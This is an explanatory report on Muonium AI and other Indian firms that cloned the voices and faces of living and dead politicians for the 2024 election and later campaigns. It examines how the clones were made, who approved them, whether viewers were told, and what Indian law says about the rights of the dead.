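# Muonium AI and the cloning of Indian politicians for the 2024 election

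## The company, its clones and how they were made

Muonium AI is a small company in Chennai, the capital of the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, that makes synthetic voices and videos for films and political campaigns. Senthil Nayagam, an AI engineer, founded it in 2023. The company became widely known in January 2024 through a video of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister (head of government) of the state who had died in 2018. In the video, the cloned Karunanidhi congratulated an old friend on his autobiography and praised the leadership of his own son, M. K. Stalin, who was then chief minister.

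The video was a deepfake, meaning video, audio or an image that uses AI to make a real person seem to say or do something they did not. The speech came from a voice clone, a speech model trained on recordings of one person to speak new text in that person's voice. Karunanidhi's party, the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), approved the script, which makes the video a sanctioned deepfake, one approved by the person shown or by the party or campaign that speaks for them. Karunanidhi led the DMK until his death, and it governed Tamil Nadu in 2024 under Stalin.

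### The election market

India's 2024 general election created the demand for the clones. Voting ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, with results on 4 June (Reuters Institute, *AI deepfakes, bad laws*). The electorate numbered more than 968 million (New Lines Magazine, *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*), and over 640 million votes were counted (Shukla and Schneier, 2024, *AI's 'positive role' during Indian polls amidst deepfakes disinformation*). India has more than 2,600 political parties (Shukla, 2024, *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*). The Center for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit that tracks election spending, expected the election to cost $16 billion.

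How much of that money went on AI is uncertain. Several sources give a figure of $50 million, but they describe it differently. Shukla gives it as an estimate of what parties would spend on AI-generated campaign material during the year, without saying who made the estimate. The technology publication Rest of World also reported it as a projection, according to the summary in Best of AI's *AI companies are making millions producing election content in India* (2024). In New Lines Magazine, it is the amount parties had reportedly spent on authorized content alone. A forecast seems to have been repeated as actual spending. Another estimate put the business at $60 million. Both figures are best read as orders of magnitude, and either would be less than half of one per cent of the expected $16 billion.

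Countercurrents' *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated AI Landscape* (2025) describes a firm, iToConnect, that made 25 million AI-generated calls to voters in the neighbouring southern states of Telangana and Andhra Pradesh within two weeks. Each call cost half a rupee, against four rupees for a human operator. All the calls together would have cost about 12.5 million rupees, or roughly $150,000, so total spending is a poor guide to how many voters heard a cloned voice.

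Most of the suppliers were tiny. Muonium's best-known rival, Polymath Solutions, had nine people under Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who trades as "The Indian Deepfaker". Jadoun told Marketplace's *The dark side of AI in India's election* that revenue had grown fivefold in six months and that requests had risen from two or three a year to more than 250. Nayagam told Kamble (2024), in an interview for the Indian magazine Swarajya, that buyers wanted to keep up, because a party that lacks what its competitor has will look as if it is lagging. He expected the 2024 election to be "more of a trial basis", with heavier use at the next one.

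Tamil Nadu especially suited this trade because people had moved between its film industry and its politics for decades. Karunanidhi wrote for the screen before he governed. The film star M. G. Ramachandran, known as MGR, broke with Karunanidhi in the 1970s and founded the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (AIADMK), the DMK's long-standing rival, which the former actress J. Jayalalithaa later led until her death in 2016. Voters knew these leaders' faces and voices well, and their careers in front of cameras and microphones left plenty of recordings. Their successors have had less hold on the public. Political observers told The South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025) that today's leaders can run governments but cannot start movements, and AI firms told the same outlet that the state's crossover of film and politics made it the perfect place to grow. That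 crossover has continued. In April 2026 the film star C. Joseph Vijay, founder of a new party, backed a candidate in the town of Kumbakonam by hologram, according to Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms to woo voters raises concerns* (2026). By September Vijay was chief minister, and fraudsters were circulating deepfakes of him that offered viewers financial aid, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Impersonates Tamil Nadu Chief Minister in Financial Scam* (2026).

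### From a dance reel to a dead leader's speech

Nayagam did not set out to work in elections. "My startup is not an election startup," he told Kamble in April 2024, at the height of the campaign. According to its website, Muonium AI started in April 2023 and has a staff of ten. Its first pitch was to YouTubers and Instagrammers who wanted film-quality pictures without a film budget; Gupta quotes it from Nayagam's LinkedIn page in *Can Deepfake Jeopardize Elections 2024?* A similar post promised film-makers cheaper subtitles, dubbing and post-production.

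Nayagam's first success was a dance clip. The actress Tamannaah Bhatia, who performed the hit song "Kaavaalaa" in the Tamil film *Jailer*, had posted a reel of herself dancing to it with two others. Nayagam replaced her face with that of another actress, Simran, and then made a second version in which all three dancers had Simran's face. The News Minute's *Another AI deepfake* called the likeness disturbingly realistic. The News Minute also reproduced Nayagam's post of the clip from 11 July 2023, three months after the company began.

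A face swap of this kind keeps the real body, movement and music, and the software only has to fit a new face to an existing head. Muonium's next experiments generated the performance itself. Nayagam told Shukla that the company had tried out "what fans would like" and produced a song of the actor Rajinikanth in the voice of S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, who had sung for the actor on screen for years and died during the COVID-19 pandemic. (The OECD's *SP Balasubrahmanyam's Family Takes Legal Action Over Unauthorized AI Voice Recreation* (2024) reports that the singer's family has since sent a legal notice over his cloned voice to the makers of a Telugu film, *Keedaa Cola*, rather than to Muonium.) The song brought in private customers who were in mourning and wanted the company to recreate their relatives, and Nayagam came to see resurrection as something it could sell.

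In September 2023 Nayagam cloned the voice of a living politician, Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and used it to produce Modi's monthly Hindi radio talk, *Mann Ki Baat* ("From the Heart"), in eight languages. The clone demonstrated how a national leader could use the technique in a country with 22 official languages. The company was still giving journalists a sample the following spring, when Shukla published it. Separately, a government translation tool, Bhashini, had translated one of Modi's Hindi speeches into Tamil as he gave it. From October 2025, listeners could hear the real programme in Modi's AI-generated voice in Tamil, Bengali, Marathi and several other languages, according to India Tribune's *PM Modi's 'Mann Ki Baat' now available in regional languages* and LatestLY's *Mann Ki Baat 2025* (2025). Neither article connects the broadcasts with Muonium.

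The next commission was a clone of Karunanidhi, shown on 23 January 2024 when T. R. Baalu, an 82-year-old DMK politician and a friend of the dead leader, launched his autobiography before a live audience. The clone appeared on a large screen in Karunanidhi's usual yellow shawl, white shirt and dark glasses. It spoke for eight minutes, congratulating Baalu and commending Stalin's leadership of the state. Nayagam told Shukla that the job reached him through contacts in the film industry and was meant for a private event, which "quickly became viral and political". That account is hard to reconcile fully with the occasion, since Baalu, Karunanidhi and Stalin all belonged to the governing party, and several Tamil news channels carried the video live.

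In the broadcast, Karunanidhi's lips were visibly out of sync with his words, but faults that show up on close viewing may not matter much on a television across the room. The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* (2024), a syndicated report from Singapore's Straits Times, describes Frieda Devadasan, a housekeeper in Chennai who watched the broadcast during a tea break and took it for old footage. She had grown up seeing Karunanidhi, and learned only days later that the speech was computer-generated.

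### How the company builds a clone

When the subject is alive and willing, the work starts in a studio. Nayagam demonstrated the procedure for NBC News. The subject first records about 20 minutes of speech, then sings, because singing captures sounds that ordinary talk leaves out. The subject is then photographed in front of a green screen, which software can replace with any setting. The recordings and photographs are used to train a model of the person, and finished clips are ready within hours. Countercurrents likewise lists 20 minutes of speech and a few photographs as the inputs for Muonium's work.

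Cloning a politician on video poses two separate problems, the voice and the face. A speech model learns how one person turns text into sound, including the pitch, pacing and texture of the voice, and can then read out any script its operator types. The recordings used for training need variety as well as length, because the model can only approximate sounds that are missing from them. Translation makes this harder. Tamil, for instance, has a "zh" consonant that Hindi lacks, so a clone trained on Hindi speech has no example of it to copy. For the face, software has to produce frames in which the mouth, jaw and cheeks move as they would if the person were really saying the words. In the Karunanidhi video the voice was convincing, but viewers could see that the lips were slightly out of step with it.

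Karunanidhi was dead and could not record a studio session, so Nayagam relied on recordings already in public circulation. He modelled the leader's appearance in the 1990s, some two decades before his death. Video from that period was poor, and blurred frames give a model little detail to learn from, especially around the mouth, where movements are small and fast. Old speeches were also recorded on cheap microphones, with crowd noise and echo. An engineer must remove these flaws or the clone may reproduce them. The green-screen studio session is meant to avoid these problems.

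The work includes writing in the leader's style. A strategist at another firm, who spoke to The South First under a changed name, described studying a leader's history, speeches and catchphrases before fitting the client's message to them. A clone with the right voice but the wrong phrasing would not persuade people who had listened to the leader for fifty years.

Nayagam told the Straits Times, in a report carried by The Nation Thailand, that a video of this sort used to take a visual-effects artist three days and that AI had cut both time and cost "to a fraction". He sells such videos, and he named no specific job to support the claim. Jadoun described a similar saving. He told Shukla that a piece of AI content once took him seven days, and that he could now swap a face in under three minutes for less than $5, starting from a single image. An eight-minute speech with a new voice takes more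 work than a face swap. The company's current website, Muonium AI Studios' *AI-Driven Creative Studio*, promises clients storyboards, first renders and voice tests "within days". This is probably a better guide to a real commission, which involves rounds of scripts and corrections.

Muonium's equipment is modest by the standards of the AI industry. Nayagam told Kamble that he tries every open model he can find, including Chinese ones, but prefers small ones that run on his own machines. He estimated that Grok, the large language model released by Elon Musk's company, needed about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory and a server costing three to four million rupees (very roughly $36,000 to $48,000). He would not spend that on something that "doesn't solve my use case". He added that server time costs nearly twice as much in India as in the United States. A ten-person firm and its competitors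 could therefore enter the market without building a frontier model, which helps to explain why it is often unclear who made a given clip.

### Who made which Karunanidhi

A deepfake of Karunanidhi appeared at two events that January. On 21 January, two days before the book launch, it addressed a conference of the DMK's youth wing in Salem and drew applause for accusing Modi's government of "robbing the state" of its share of funds. Many later accounts merge the two events or misdate them. The Nation Thailand places the book launch a month after the conference, but Shukla puts both in January, and the *DMK* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the Karunanidhi deepfakes to 23 January.

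Muonium almost certainly made the book-launch video. Nayagam has described the commission, and The Nation Thailand, Shukla and Gupta all credit him or his company with the video. The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, also names Muonium as the maker of a Karunanidhi video.

The DMK, however, told Al Jazeera that its own digital wing had made the youth-conference video. The party was in a position to know, and nothing in Nayagam's interviews contradicts its account. The Straits Times reporter covered both events in one article and credited Muonium with the second video, but named no maker for the youth-conference one. *Deepfakes Become Politics as Usual*, a newsletter digest of Al Jazeera's reporting, is confusing on this point because it mentions "videos" released by the governing party and says that Muonium built the model, so a reader would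 naturally credit the company with all of them.

The South First reports that Muonium "famously created" a video of Karunanidhi praising Stalin on the DMK's 75th anniversary. The DMK was founded in September 1949, so that anniversary fell in September 2024, more than three months after the election results. Muonium may well have made a second video for the occasion, but it is at least as likely that the reporter attached the known book-launch video to the wrong event. The book-launch video was the famous one, and it also praised Stalin. The article quotes Nayagam at length on other work but not on the anniversary.

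The other claim comes from Sky News, which reported in May 2024 that Nayagam had created a deepfake of Karunanidhi that was "subsequently put on the campaign trail, endorsing various candidates". The report doesn't make clear who produced the endorsements, and it names no candidate or date that would settle the question. Muonium could have made new clips for candidates, or campaigns could have re-edited the existing video or used a clone of their own. Nayagam's only remark on the subject is about a single video: "We accidentally started the trend with this video." Even this is overstated, since the DMK had already put Karunanidhi on a screen in Salem two days earlier. Nayagam's video was the one that attracted the foreign press, which is perhaps what he meant.

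The company's site advertises campaign deepfakes "in every Indian language" and clients across continents, but lists no politician who has bought one. Muonium AI Studios' *Media Coverage* page still contains a web template's instruction to replace the sample links with real stories. So the only firmly documented political work from the election period is one commissioned video and one demonstration of Modi's voice. That is little work for a company that so many articles treat as a leader in the field. However, campaign work can easily go unreported, and Nayagam told the Straits Times that he was in talks with many parties.

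### After the election

Nayagam had told Kamble that elections would be over in two months and that films were the real business. But by June 2025, with a state election due the following spring, Muonium was making AI-generated films for the Pattali Makkal Katchi (PMK), a party with its base among the Vanniyars, a large caste community in northern Tamil Nadu. The films draw on the *Vanniyar Puranam*, the community's origin legend, which features sages and a king who emerges from fire. Nayagam told The South First that such stories can make people feel part of "something with a rich legacy", and that producing its own material is one way for a party to keep control of its narrative. The films appeal to a community's sense of its own past, whereas the Karunanidhi video relied on an endorsement, made by putting new words into the mouth of a leader voters remember.

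During the April 2026 state campaign, he was still predicting huge demand for AI and virtual reality in future elections, according to Khaleej Times. The company, now called Muonium AI Studios, works from a ground-floor flat in Vadapalani, a Chennai neighbourhood long associated with film studios.

Its larger project of 2026 is a film of the *Kamba Ramayanam*, the medieval poet Kambar's Tamil version of the Ramayana epic. The choice follows closely from what Nayagam had told Kamble two years earlier, when he complained that *Avengers: Endgame* had needed some 2,500 people and nearly $300 million, and that an expensive Indian film based on the Ramayana had still looked bad. He argued that a small team with good tools could make such films for far less and release them in every Indian language, using the dubbing methods he had tried out on the prime minister's radio talk.

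## Why the makers and parties call the work legitimate

### The case for the videos

Nayagam's first argument for political clones is that they cost less than rallies. "Bringing crowds is a difficult thing," he told AFP in a report carried by The Star, and a party can put on only so many laser and drone shows. He sees a "very charismatic" dead speaker as a new way to catch voters' attention. Marketplace reported that reaching voters with AI costs a tenth as much as a big rally. Nayagam told the Indian website Local Samosa (2024) that he had charged 700,000 rupees, about $8,400, for the Karunanidhi video. *How AI Synthesised Media Shapes Voter Perception*, in Al Jazeera Journalism Review, includes his remark to Rest of World that each candidate would spend over a million rupees on AI.

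The saving is easier to see for phone calls and WhatsApp messages than for the Karunanidhi videos. Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024) reports that the youth conference alone drew 500,000 supporters. Somebody had to organise and pay for that event and the book launch anyway, so the clone added both an attraction and an expense.

Scale and language are better arguments for the clones. Nayagam told Kamble that constituencies had grown too large for candidates to knock on every door. He said a message that addresses a voter by name can make that person feel noticed, even if they realise software produced it. He thought first-time voters would sit through two or three minutes of video but never an hour. Clones also let candidates speak to constituents in languages the candidates don't know. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can deepfakes be good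 for democracy?* lists the translation of Modi's speeches among the uses of AI that have arguably benefited Indian democracy. In *AI is changing how elections are fought*, Purtill (2024) reported for Australia's ABC News that Muonium had already cloned the voices of 45 current and former Indian leaders, including Mahatma Gandhi.

The DMK's spokesman, Dharanidharan Selvam, told Al Jazeera that the youth-conference video was meant "to encourage and enthuse the cadres", the party's rank-and-file workers. He told the Straits Times, in the report carried by The Nation Thailand, that AI videos were a novelty the party wanted to use "as entertainment to draw crowds". A clone could also introduce Karunanidhi, the party's former leader, to young voters. He gave his last public interview in 2016, when the youngest voters in the 2024 election were about ten.

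The clone's speech in Salem went beyond entertainment. It blamed the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), Modi's party, for the loss of states' rights and urged young members to fight for a democratic future. The DMK also took a harsher view of the technique when a rival used it. In 2025 the film star Vijay's new party released an AI video in which C. N. Annadurai, the DMK's dead founder, criticised the DMK and endorsed Vijay. NDTV's *DMK's Annadurai 'Endorses' Vijay In AI Video, DMK Says 'Cheap Tactic'* quotes another DMK spokesman, A. Saravanan, who called it "a cheap tactic for political gain". Saravanan objected to "misusing" AI for politics when it could serve social good, and the Salem speech is hard to defend by that standard. The DMK could instead have argued that only Annadurai's own party may speak for him.

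### Do viewers know?

Other makers argue that the clones fool nobody, so the usual complaint about deepfakes doesn't apply. The strategist who spoke to The South First under a pseudonym said that "of course" people know the videos are AI-generated. Party speakers used to tell audiences what a dead leader would have wanted, he said, and now they can show the leader saying it. Techdirt's *Dead Politicians Hit The Campaign Trail For India's Billion-Voter Election* likewise calls this a relatively benign kind of deepfake compared with those meant to trick people.

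The argument depends on viewers knowing that the clips are AI-generated, but Nayagam himself told Local Samosa that no one, "especially viewers", can tell a deepfake from an original. Frieda Devadasan, a Chennai housekeeper, took the Karunanidhi broadcast for old footage. Jadoun told AFP that many Indians believe what AI produces is true.

Jadoun's own projects differ in how openly they disclose the use of AI. He described to Sky News an automated call in which the cloned voice first tells the voter that it is an AI-generated avatar. But a 2024 feature reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes him filming a politician called Rathore for a clone that would convince 300,000 potential voters they had had a personalised conversation with Rathore.

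Nayagam also told Local Samosa that his videos of dead politicians evoke nostalgia "without attempting to influence people's voting perceptions". That is not a credible description of the Karunanidhi video, which went through Stalin's record in office, including cancelled student debt and cash payments for the poor. In the same interview, he said his price depends partly on how many voters the client is targeting. He later told Marketplace how a campaign might pick an unemployed young man and promise him a government job within three months, which "might inspire this guy to go and vote". The example was hypothetical, but he plainly understood the product as a means of persuasion.

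A better defence is that campaigns exist to persuade. After the vote, Shukla and Schneier concluded that parties, candidates and activists had mostly used AI constructively, despite fears of widespread disinformation. Their conclusion supports the trade in general but doesn't establish whether a particular maker behaved well.

### Muonium's account of its practice

The book-launch video is the only commission whose approvals are on record in any detail. Nayagam told Al Jazeera that local DMK members supplied the script and party personnel vetted it. Al Jazeera also reported that Baalu's team approved the video, though Baalu did not respond to a request for comment. The evidence for labelling is stronger because Al Jazeera described the videos directly, reporting that both the book-launch and youth-conference clips were "clearly labelled as AI-generated". Devadasan either missed the label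 or saw a broadcast without one.

Nayagam has given two versions of how he got the job. He told Local Samosa that DMK representatives had approached him in 2023, but he told Shukla that the approach came from the film industry. Both could be true if the party used a go-between from the film business. He doesn't name the person who agreed to the job in either version. This matters because the video's legitimacy rests on the party's approval. Whether a party can consent for a dead leader at all is also disputed.

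Nayagam described his rules for choosing clients mainly in an interview for NBC News's *How AI is changing elections around the world*, published as the results came in. He said he tries to deal with campaign managers rather than politicians, and works with only a few of them. "I prefer to say no over being sorry for it," he explained. He also has a commercial reason, having earlier complained to Local Samosa that party politicians have egos and take a long time to approve anything.

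He also told NBC News that he had "solidly refused" requests to alter something said in Parliament and to create fake telephone conversations. Such fakes are worth making only if viewers take them as evidence, whereas viewers may recognise a speech by a dead man as a performance. Making them also carried a clear legal risk, and NBC News attributed his caution to the arrests over deepfakes of politicians such as Home Minister Amit Shah.

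Nayagam declined to name the parties that had approached him, so reporters could not ask them what he had turned down. Jadoun's experience makes the refusals believable. He told Bali and Varier (2024), in *Deepfakes take just minutes to make with artificial intelligence*, that party representatives had asked him to fake gaffes by opposition candidates and to put their faces on sexually explicit material. One party wanted a deliberately poor fake of its own candidate, which it could use to cast doubt on any damaging genuine video. Jadoun said that most of about 200 requests were unethical and that his team had rejected them, though he told Sky News the share was 45 to 50 per cent. Parties evidently did ask for unethical work, but Jadoun is also describing his own conduct, and he admitted to AFP that the line was "very thin" and that "sometimes even we get confused".

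The Modi clone fits the company's account of itself least well. Nayagam posted a four-minute clip of the cloned radio talk on X, and he told Al Jazeera that interest in such work grew rapidly afterwards. Al Jazeera and Shukla both describe the clip without mentioning permission, and no known report shows that Modi approved it. Consent is also unclear for the 45 cloned voices, since Gandhi died in 1948 and Purtill does not say who, if anyone, approved the others. A translated radio talk is far less harmful than an invented endorsement, but Nayagam still cloned a serving prime minister, apparently without asking him, and gained business from it.

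### The ministry's advisory and the manifesto

On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before deploying "under-tested and unreliable" AI models for Indian users. The notice followed a December 2023 advisory prompted by worries about deepfakes. It also asked platforms to guard against bias, as Nachiappan (2024) explains in *India's Nimble AI Approach*. According to Shukla, it asked them to protect the electoral process and label synthetic media as well. Such advisories are not binding under Indian law, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP points out, but a ministry that issues one may go on to legislate.

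Nayagam told Kamble the notice was "a very vague document" and asked whether it covered parodies and memes. He pictured a Chennai startup taking its product to an official in Delhi, waiting weeks or months, and perhaps never getting an answer. If India required that to do business, he said, AI companies might leave.

The permission rule lasted two weeks. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state responsible, said it did not apply to startups, and on 15 March the ministry replaced the notice with one that dropped the requirement, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The ministry sent the new text to eight large social media companies and emphasised labelling, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). Nachiappan takes the reversal as evidence of a nimble government, though a small company could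 equally conclude that rules might arrive without warning.

Nayagam and Jadoun joined another AI startup in creating the Ethical AI Coalition Manifesto, a voluntary statement of principles for developing and using AI responsibly. *Artificial Intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th General Elections* (Majumdar, 2024) presents the manifesto as the companies' response to the advisory. Nayagam gave Kamble a broader reason, that a blanket ban would hurt his company and hundreds of startups that did not yet exist. He deliberately announced the pledge before the election was called.

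Three companies had signed when Kamble's interview appeared on 1 April: Muonium, the AI dubbing company Dubverse, and Jadoun's Polymath. Nayagam said that more startups had read the text and were seeking formal approval. Some needed permission from lawyers or investors, who wanted to know whether signing would shut the startups out of certain business. Their hesitation suggests that they expected the promise to lose them work.

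The manifesto has seven or eight points in everyday language, which Nayagam described as "not legal wording at all". Its signatories promise to protect data privacy and to keep AI from being used to "manipulate elections, spread misinformation, or undermine public trust in political institutions", in the words Majumdar quotes. They also rule out child sexual abuse material. Nayagam summed up the election pledge as a promise not to create "any fake content", presumably meaning content that deceives people, since a literal reading would forbid the Karunanidhi speech.

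The Christian Science Monitor reports two more precise standards: members may not defame opposition leaders, and their videos must carry a clear stamp saying they are AI-generated. Any viewer can check for the stamp, so that requirement is the easiest part of the pledge to hold a company to. The rest leaves a good deal to the signatory's judgment. It is unclear, for instance, whether Jadoun's plan to make 300,000 people believe they are having a personal conversation would count as manipulating an election.

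No report describes an auditor, a complaints process or a penalty to enforce the manifesto. Nayagam instead pointed to his own visibility, telling Kamble that he gives interviews and his phone number is public, so "I will be implicated very easily" if he makes something bad. This does restrain a well-known maker, provided that people can trace the clip to him.

The manifesto at best offers assurance about the three firms that signed it, which were not the main source of harmful deepfakes. The Christian Science Monitor found that the campaign's viral deepfakes followed no ethics guidelines, and no report links a signatory to the doctored Shah video or to the fake clips of the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi. Jadoun told Marketplace that people who want unethical material no longer need a company like his, because the tools are simple enough for a ten-year-old to use.

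### What the company says the press reported

The company now promises more than Nayagam did in 2024. On its website, Muonium AI Studios offers "fully licensed likeness models", informed consent and watermarking, and says it works with explicit consent on every project. The site is almost certainly the company's own, although its address carries the name of a different organisation, Aurosociety, and its press page is unfinished. The press page names Nayagam and lists his interviews back to the "Kaavaalaa" clip, and the site gives a Chennai studio and a 2023 founding date.

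The press page makes the coverage sound more favourable than it is. Muonium AI Studios says Al Jazeera explored "the safeguards the team follows". This is the fairest of the descriptions, since the article does cover the vetted script and the labels, though the article gives much more space to ethical and legal doubts. The page also says ABC News covered "the transparency measures behind each project". Purtill describes no such measures at Muonium; the clearly labelled clone in that article is of Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, whose own party made the videos. The company says the AFP story that NDTV ran mentions its "consent-driven likeness models". In the version The Star carried, Nayagam talks about charisma and crowds, and consent does not come up.

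In the last and most awkward example, the company says that the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM followed "the safeguards used to deliver distribution-ready visuals". But the article, *Raanjhanaa Reimagined* (Jain, 2025), describes how the producer Eros International used AI to give a tragic film a happy ending. The director had not agreed to the change, and the lead actor, Dhanush, had objected to it. Nayagam saw nothing wrong. "Everyone does it," he said, pointing out that film-makers already re-edit and dub their work for different countries.

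Industry insiders told Jain that the producer was within its rights, so Nayagam was not defending anything plainly unlawful. But he treated the owner's permission as enough, even though the man on screen objected. He had worked on much the same basis with Karunanidhi, whose party gave permission after his death.

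## Why critics object to speaking for the dead

### Old photographs and new speeches

Unlike a living politician, a dead one cannot refuse a script. Amber Sinha, a senior fellow for trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, told Al Jazeera that a deepfake the subject has approved is one thing, but that it is "quite another to resurrect a dead person and ascribe opinions to them". On this view, the DMK's vetting of the Karunanidhi script shows only that the party liked the words, not that Karunanidhi would have.

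In the book-launch speech, the clone recalled Stalin's response to the COVID pandemic and said that the nation knew how he had fought to save lives, "and so do I". Karunanidhi died before the pandemic began, so he never had an opinion on his son's handling of it, and the scriptwriters could not have learned from his old speeches what he would have thought.

Nayagam told Al Jazeera that the appeal is that "you can attribute some statements to a particular person", which "gives more value to it". The political scientist Sandeep Shastri objected to much the same thing, telling The South First that parties decide on a line and then set about "manufacturing emotional legitimacy" for it with a synthetic voice or image.

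Sinha argued that synthetic speech "goes several steps further" than a photograph of a dead politician, because the party also attributes new messages to the person. He raised the comparison himself and accepted that both trade on the dead person's popularity. The usual reply to critics is that parties have always used their dead leaders. The Congress party, for instance, went on using pictures of the former prime ministers Jawaharlal Nehru, Indira Gandhi and Rajiv Gandhi after their deaths. A poster of Indira Gandhi reminds voters which party she led, but a clone of her backing a candidate in 2024 would show them an endorsement she never gave.

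The pseudonymous strategist's comparison of clones with party speakers is closer than the makers' comparison with photographs, because party speakers also attribute opinions to the dead. But a speaker's audience can see who is guessing and discount the guess. A clone presents the guess in the leader's own voice, and viewers don't see the scriptwriter. If every viewer understood this, a clone would be little more than a vivid way of making an old claim. Sinha's objection is therefore strongest when viewers miss the label or when the script departs far from anything the leader said in life.

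### Who could agree on a leader's behalf

Devika Malik, a technology policy consultant in Delhi, told Al Jazeera that India has no enshrined rights for dead people but that consent still matters ethically. It is unclear who can give that consent, though political parties and relatives have both acted as if they could.

Karunanidhi's clone praised his son, Stalin, who led his party. Stalin's position makes this case look the simplest, because the party and the heir were unlikely to disagree. But the people who vetted the script worked for that party, and they had no reason to ask whether his father would have been less generous. It is unclear from the accounts whether Stalin saw the script himself.

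The same conflict of interest is starker with H. Vasanthakumar, a Congress member of parliament for Kanniyakumari, at India's southern tip, who died of COVID-19 in August 2020. His son Vijay Vasanth won the seat at the resulting by-election and defended it in 2024. According to Index on Censorship, a video of the dead man supporting his son appeared on Instagram four days before voting began. The candidate's own team had made it, according to a WIRED feature reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 668*. In the script, as reported in The News Minute's *Kanniyakumari Congress candidate has his deceased father's deepfake campaigning for him*, the father calls his son "my heir" and "another opportunity for me to make my dreams and goals" come true.

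Vijay Vasanth gave about as full a consent as a family can, but he was also the candidate asking for votes. He entered politics because of his father's death, so his father never had the chance to endorse him as a candidate. In the video, however, the clone mentions his own death from COVID-19 and says that he has "departed physically", so an attentive viewer could not mistake it for old footage, as Devadasan did with the Karunanidhi broadcast.

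Relatives can also disagree. Jadoun told WIRED that he had recreated Y. S. Rajasekhara Reddy, a politician who died in a helicopter crash in 2009, to endorse his son Jagan Mohan Reddy, then chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. In the same election, Rajasekhara Reddy's daughter, Y. S. Sharmila, led the state's Congress party against her brother. She could equally have claimed the family's blessing for a clone that endorsed her.

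Jayalalithaa's party, the AIADMK, was separate from her family. In February 2024, its official X account posted a minute-long clip in which her cloned voice sought support for her successor, as Shukla reported. AFP, in a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, quoted a cloned message condemning "a corrupt and useless state government", which had taken office in 2021, more than four years after she died. A company called IndiaSpeaks Research Lab also telephoned voters in Tamil Nadu with her cloned voice endorsing a candidate. WIRED reported that the company had permission from her party but not from her family.

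The family did not clearly have the better claim. Jayalalithaa left no children, and when her niece Deepa Jayakumar went to court over films about her, the film-makers' lawyers cited an article in which Deepa had admitted that she and her aunt were estranged. A party that Jayalalithaa led for decades might know her political wishes better than such a relative. But the AIADMK was itself divided over her legacy. The South First describes Edappadi K. Palaniswami as controlling the party machinery while V. Sasikala, widely seen as Jayalalithaa's confidante and true heir, kept the loyalty of some of her followers. Permission from the party therefore meant permission from the faction that had won control of it.

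Jayalalithaa also left some evidence of her own wishes. Her niece's lawyer told the court that Jayalalithaa had repeatedly defended her privacy and had obtained orders restraining publications about her. Those disputes show that she cared who told her story, but they concerned her private life and don't establish that she would have refused to campaign for her party after death.

### A founder claimed by his party's rivals

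In September 2025 Vijay's party, Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), released its video of C. N. Annadurai, who had led the DMK to power in 1967. Tamil Nadu's parties had until then mostly cloned their own dead, but TVK used the DMK's founder against his own party. In the two-and-a-half-minute video, Annadurai says that people who kept ruling with his "name and picture" had worked for their sons' advancement, and he calls for a TVK victory. News Arena India's *DMK slams 'cheap tactic' after AI-Annadurai 'endorses' Vijay* (2025) notes that the script also attacks the DMK over liquor sales but never mentions the AIADMK, which prompted speculation that Vijay wanted to keep a possible alliance open.

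If a clone's legitimacy depends on approval by the leader's own party, the Karunanidhi video is legitimate and the TVK video is not. Judging the videos by their fidelity to the leader's known views is less favorable to the DMK. The cloned Annadurai's complaint about liquor has some basis in his record, since his government enforced prohibition, but his endorsement of Vijay is invented, because Annadurai died in 1969, before Vijay was born. Karunanidhi's tribute to his son's work in the pandemic was just as much an invention, even though his party had approved it.

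The DMK's claim to Annadurai was never exclusive. The "Anna" in the AIADMK's name refers to him, and News Arena India reports that criticism of him and of MGR by the BJP's state chief helped cause a bitter split between the AIADMK and the BJP. The DMK then weakened its own protest by answering the TVK video, which it had called a cheap tactic, with an AI video of the social reformer E. V. Ramasamy, known as Periyar, according to NDTV's *Tamil Nadu Polls Turn Theatrical*. Periyar never belonged to the DMK, which Annadurai founded after breaking away from him. So the party could not consistently object to AI clones in politics, or to a party's use of a leader who had not been its member. It could object only to what the TVK had its clone say. A party that claims a dead leader's voice is in practice claiming to be the leader's true heir, and rivals can contest that claim with a clone of their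 own.

### What Indian law protects

The courts have given parties and relatives few rights they can enforce. The leading case in Tamil Nadu concerns Jayalalithaa. Her niece Deepa Jayakumar, recognised as her legal heir in 2020, sought an injunction against *Thalaivi*, a film about Jayalalithaa, and *Queen*, a web series inspired by her life. In *Deepa Jayakumar Versus A.L. Vijay* (2021) (A. L. Vijay is a film director, not the politician), two Madras High Court judges considered whether she had inherited a right to stop the productions.

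The judges held that a person's privacy, reputation and personality rights (legal control over the use of one's name, face and voice) end at death, and that heirs cannot inherit them like land or goods. They relied partly on a 2007 Madras ruling about the dead bandit Veerappan, and partly on one judge's statement in the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment that the right "extinguishes with human being". They added that the film-makers did not need the niece's consent, because freedom of expression does not oblige a film-maker to tell one version of the facts.

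The Delhi High Court reached the same result in a dispute over the Bollywood actor Sushant Singh Rajput, who died in June 2020. His father tried to stop the streaming of the film *Nyay: The Justice*. In *Krishna Kishore Singh vs Sarla A Saraogi & Ors*, Hari Shankar (2023) ruled that the actor's rights of privacy, publicity and personality "died with the death of SSR", and that the makers did not need his father's permission.

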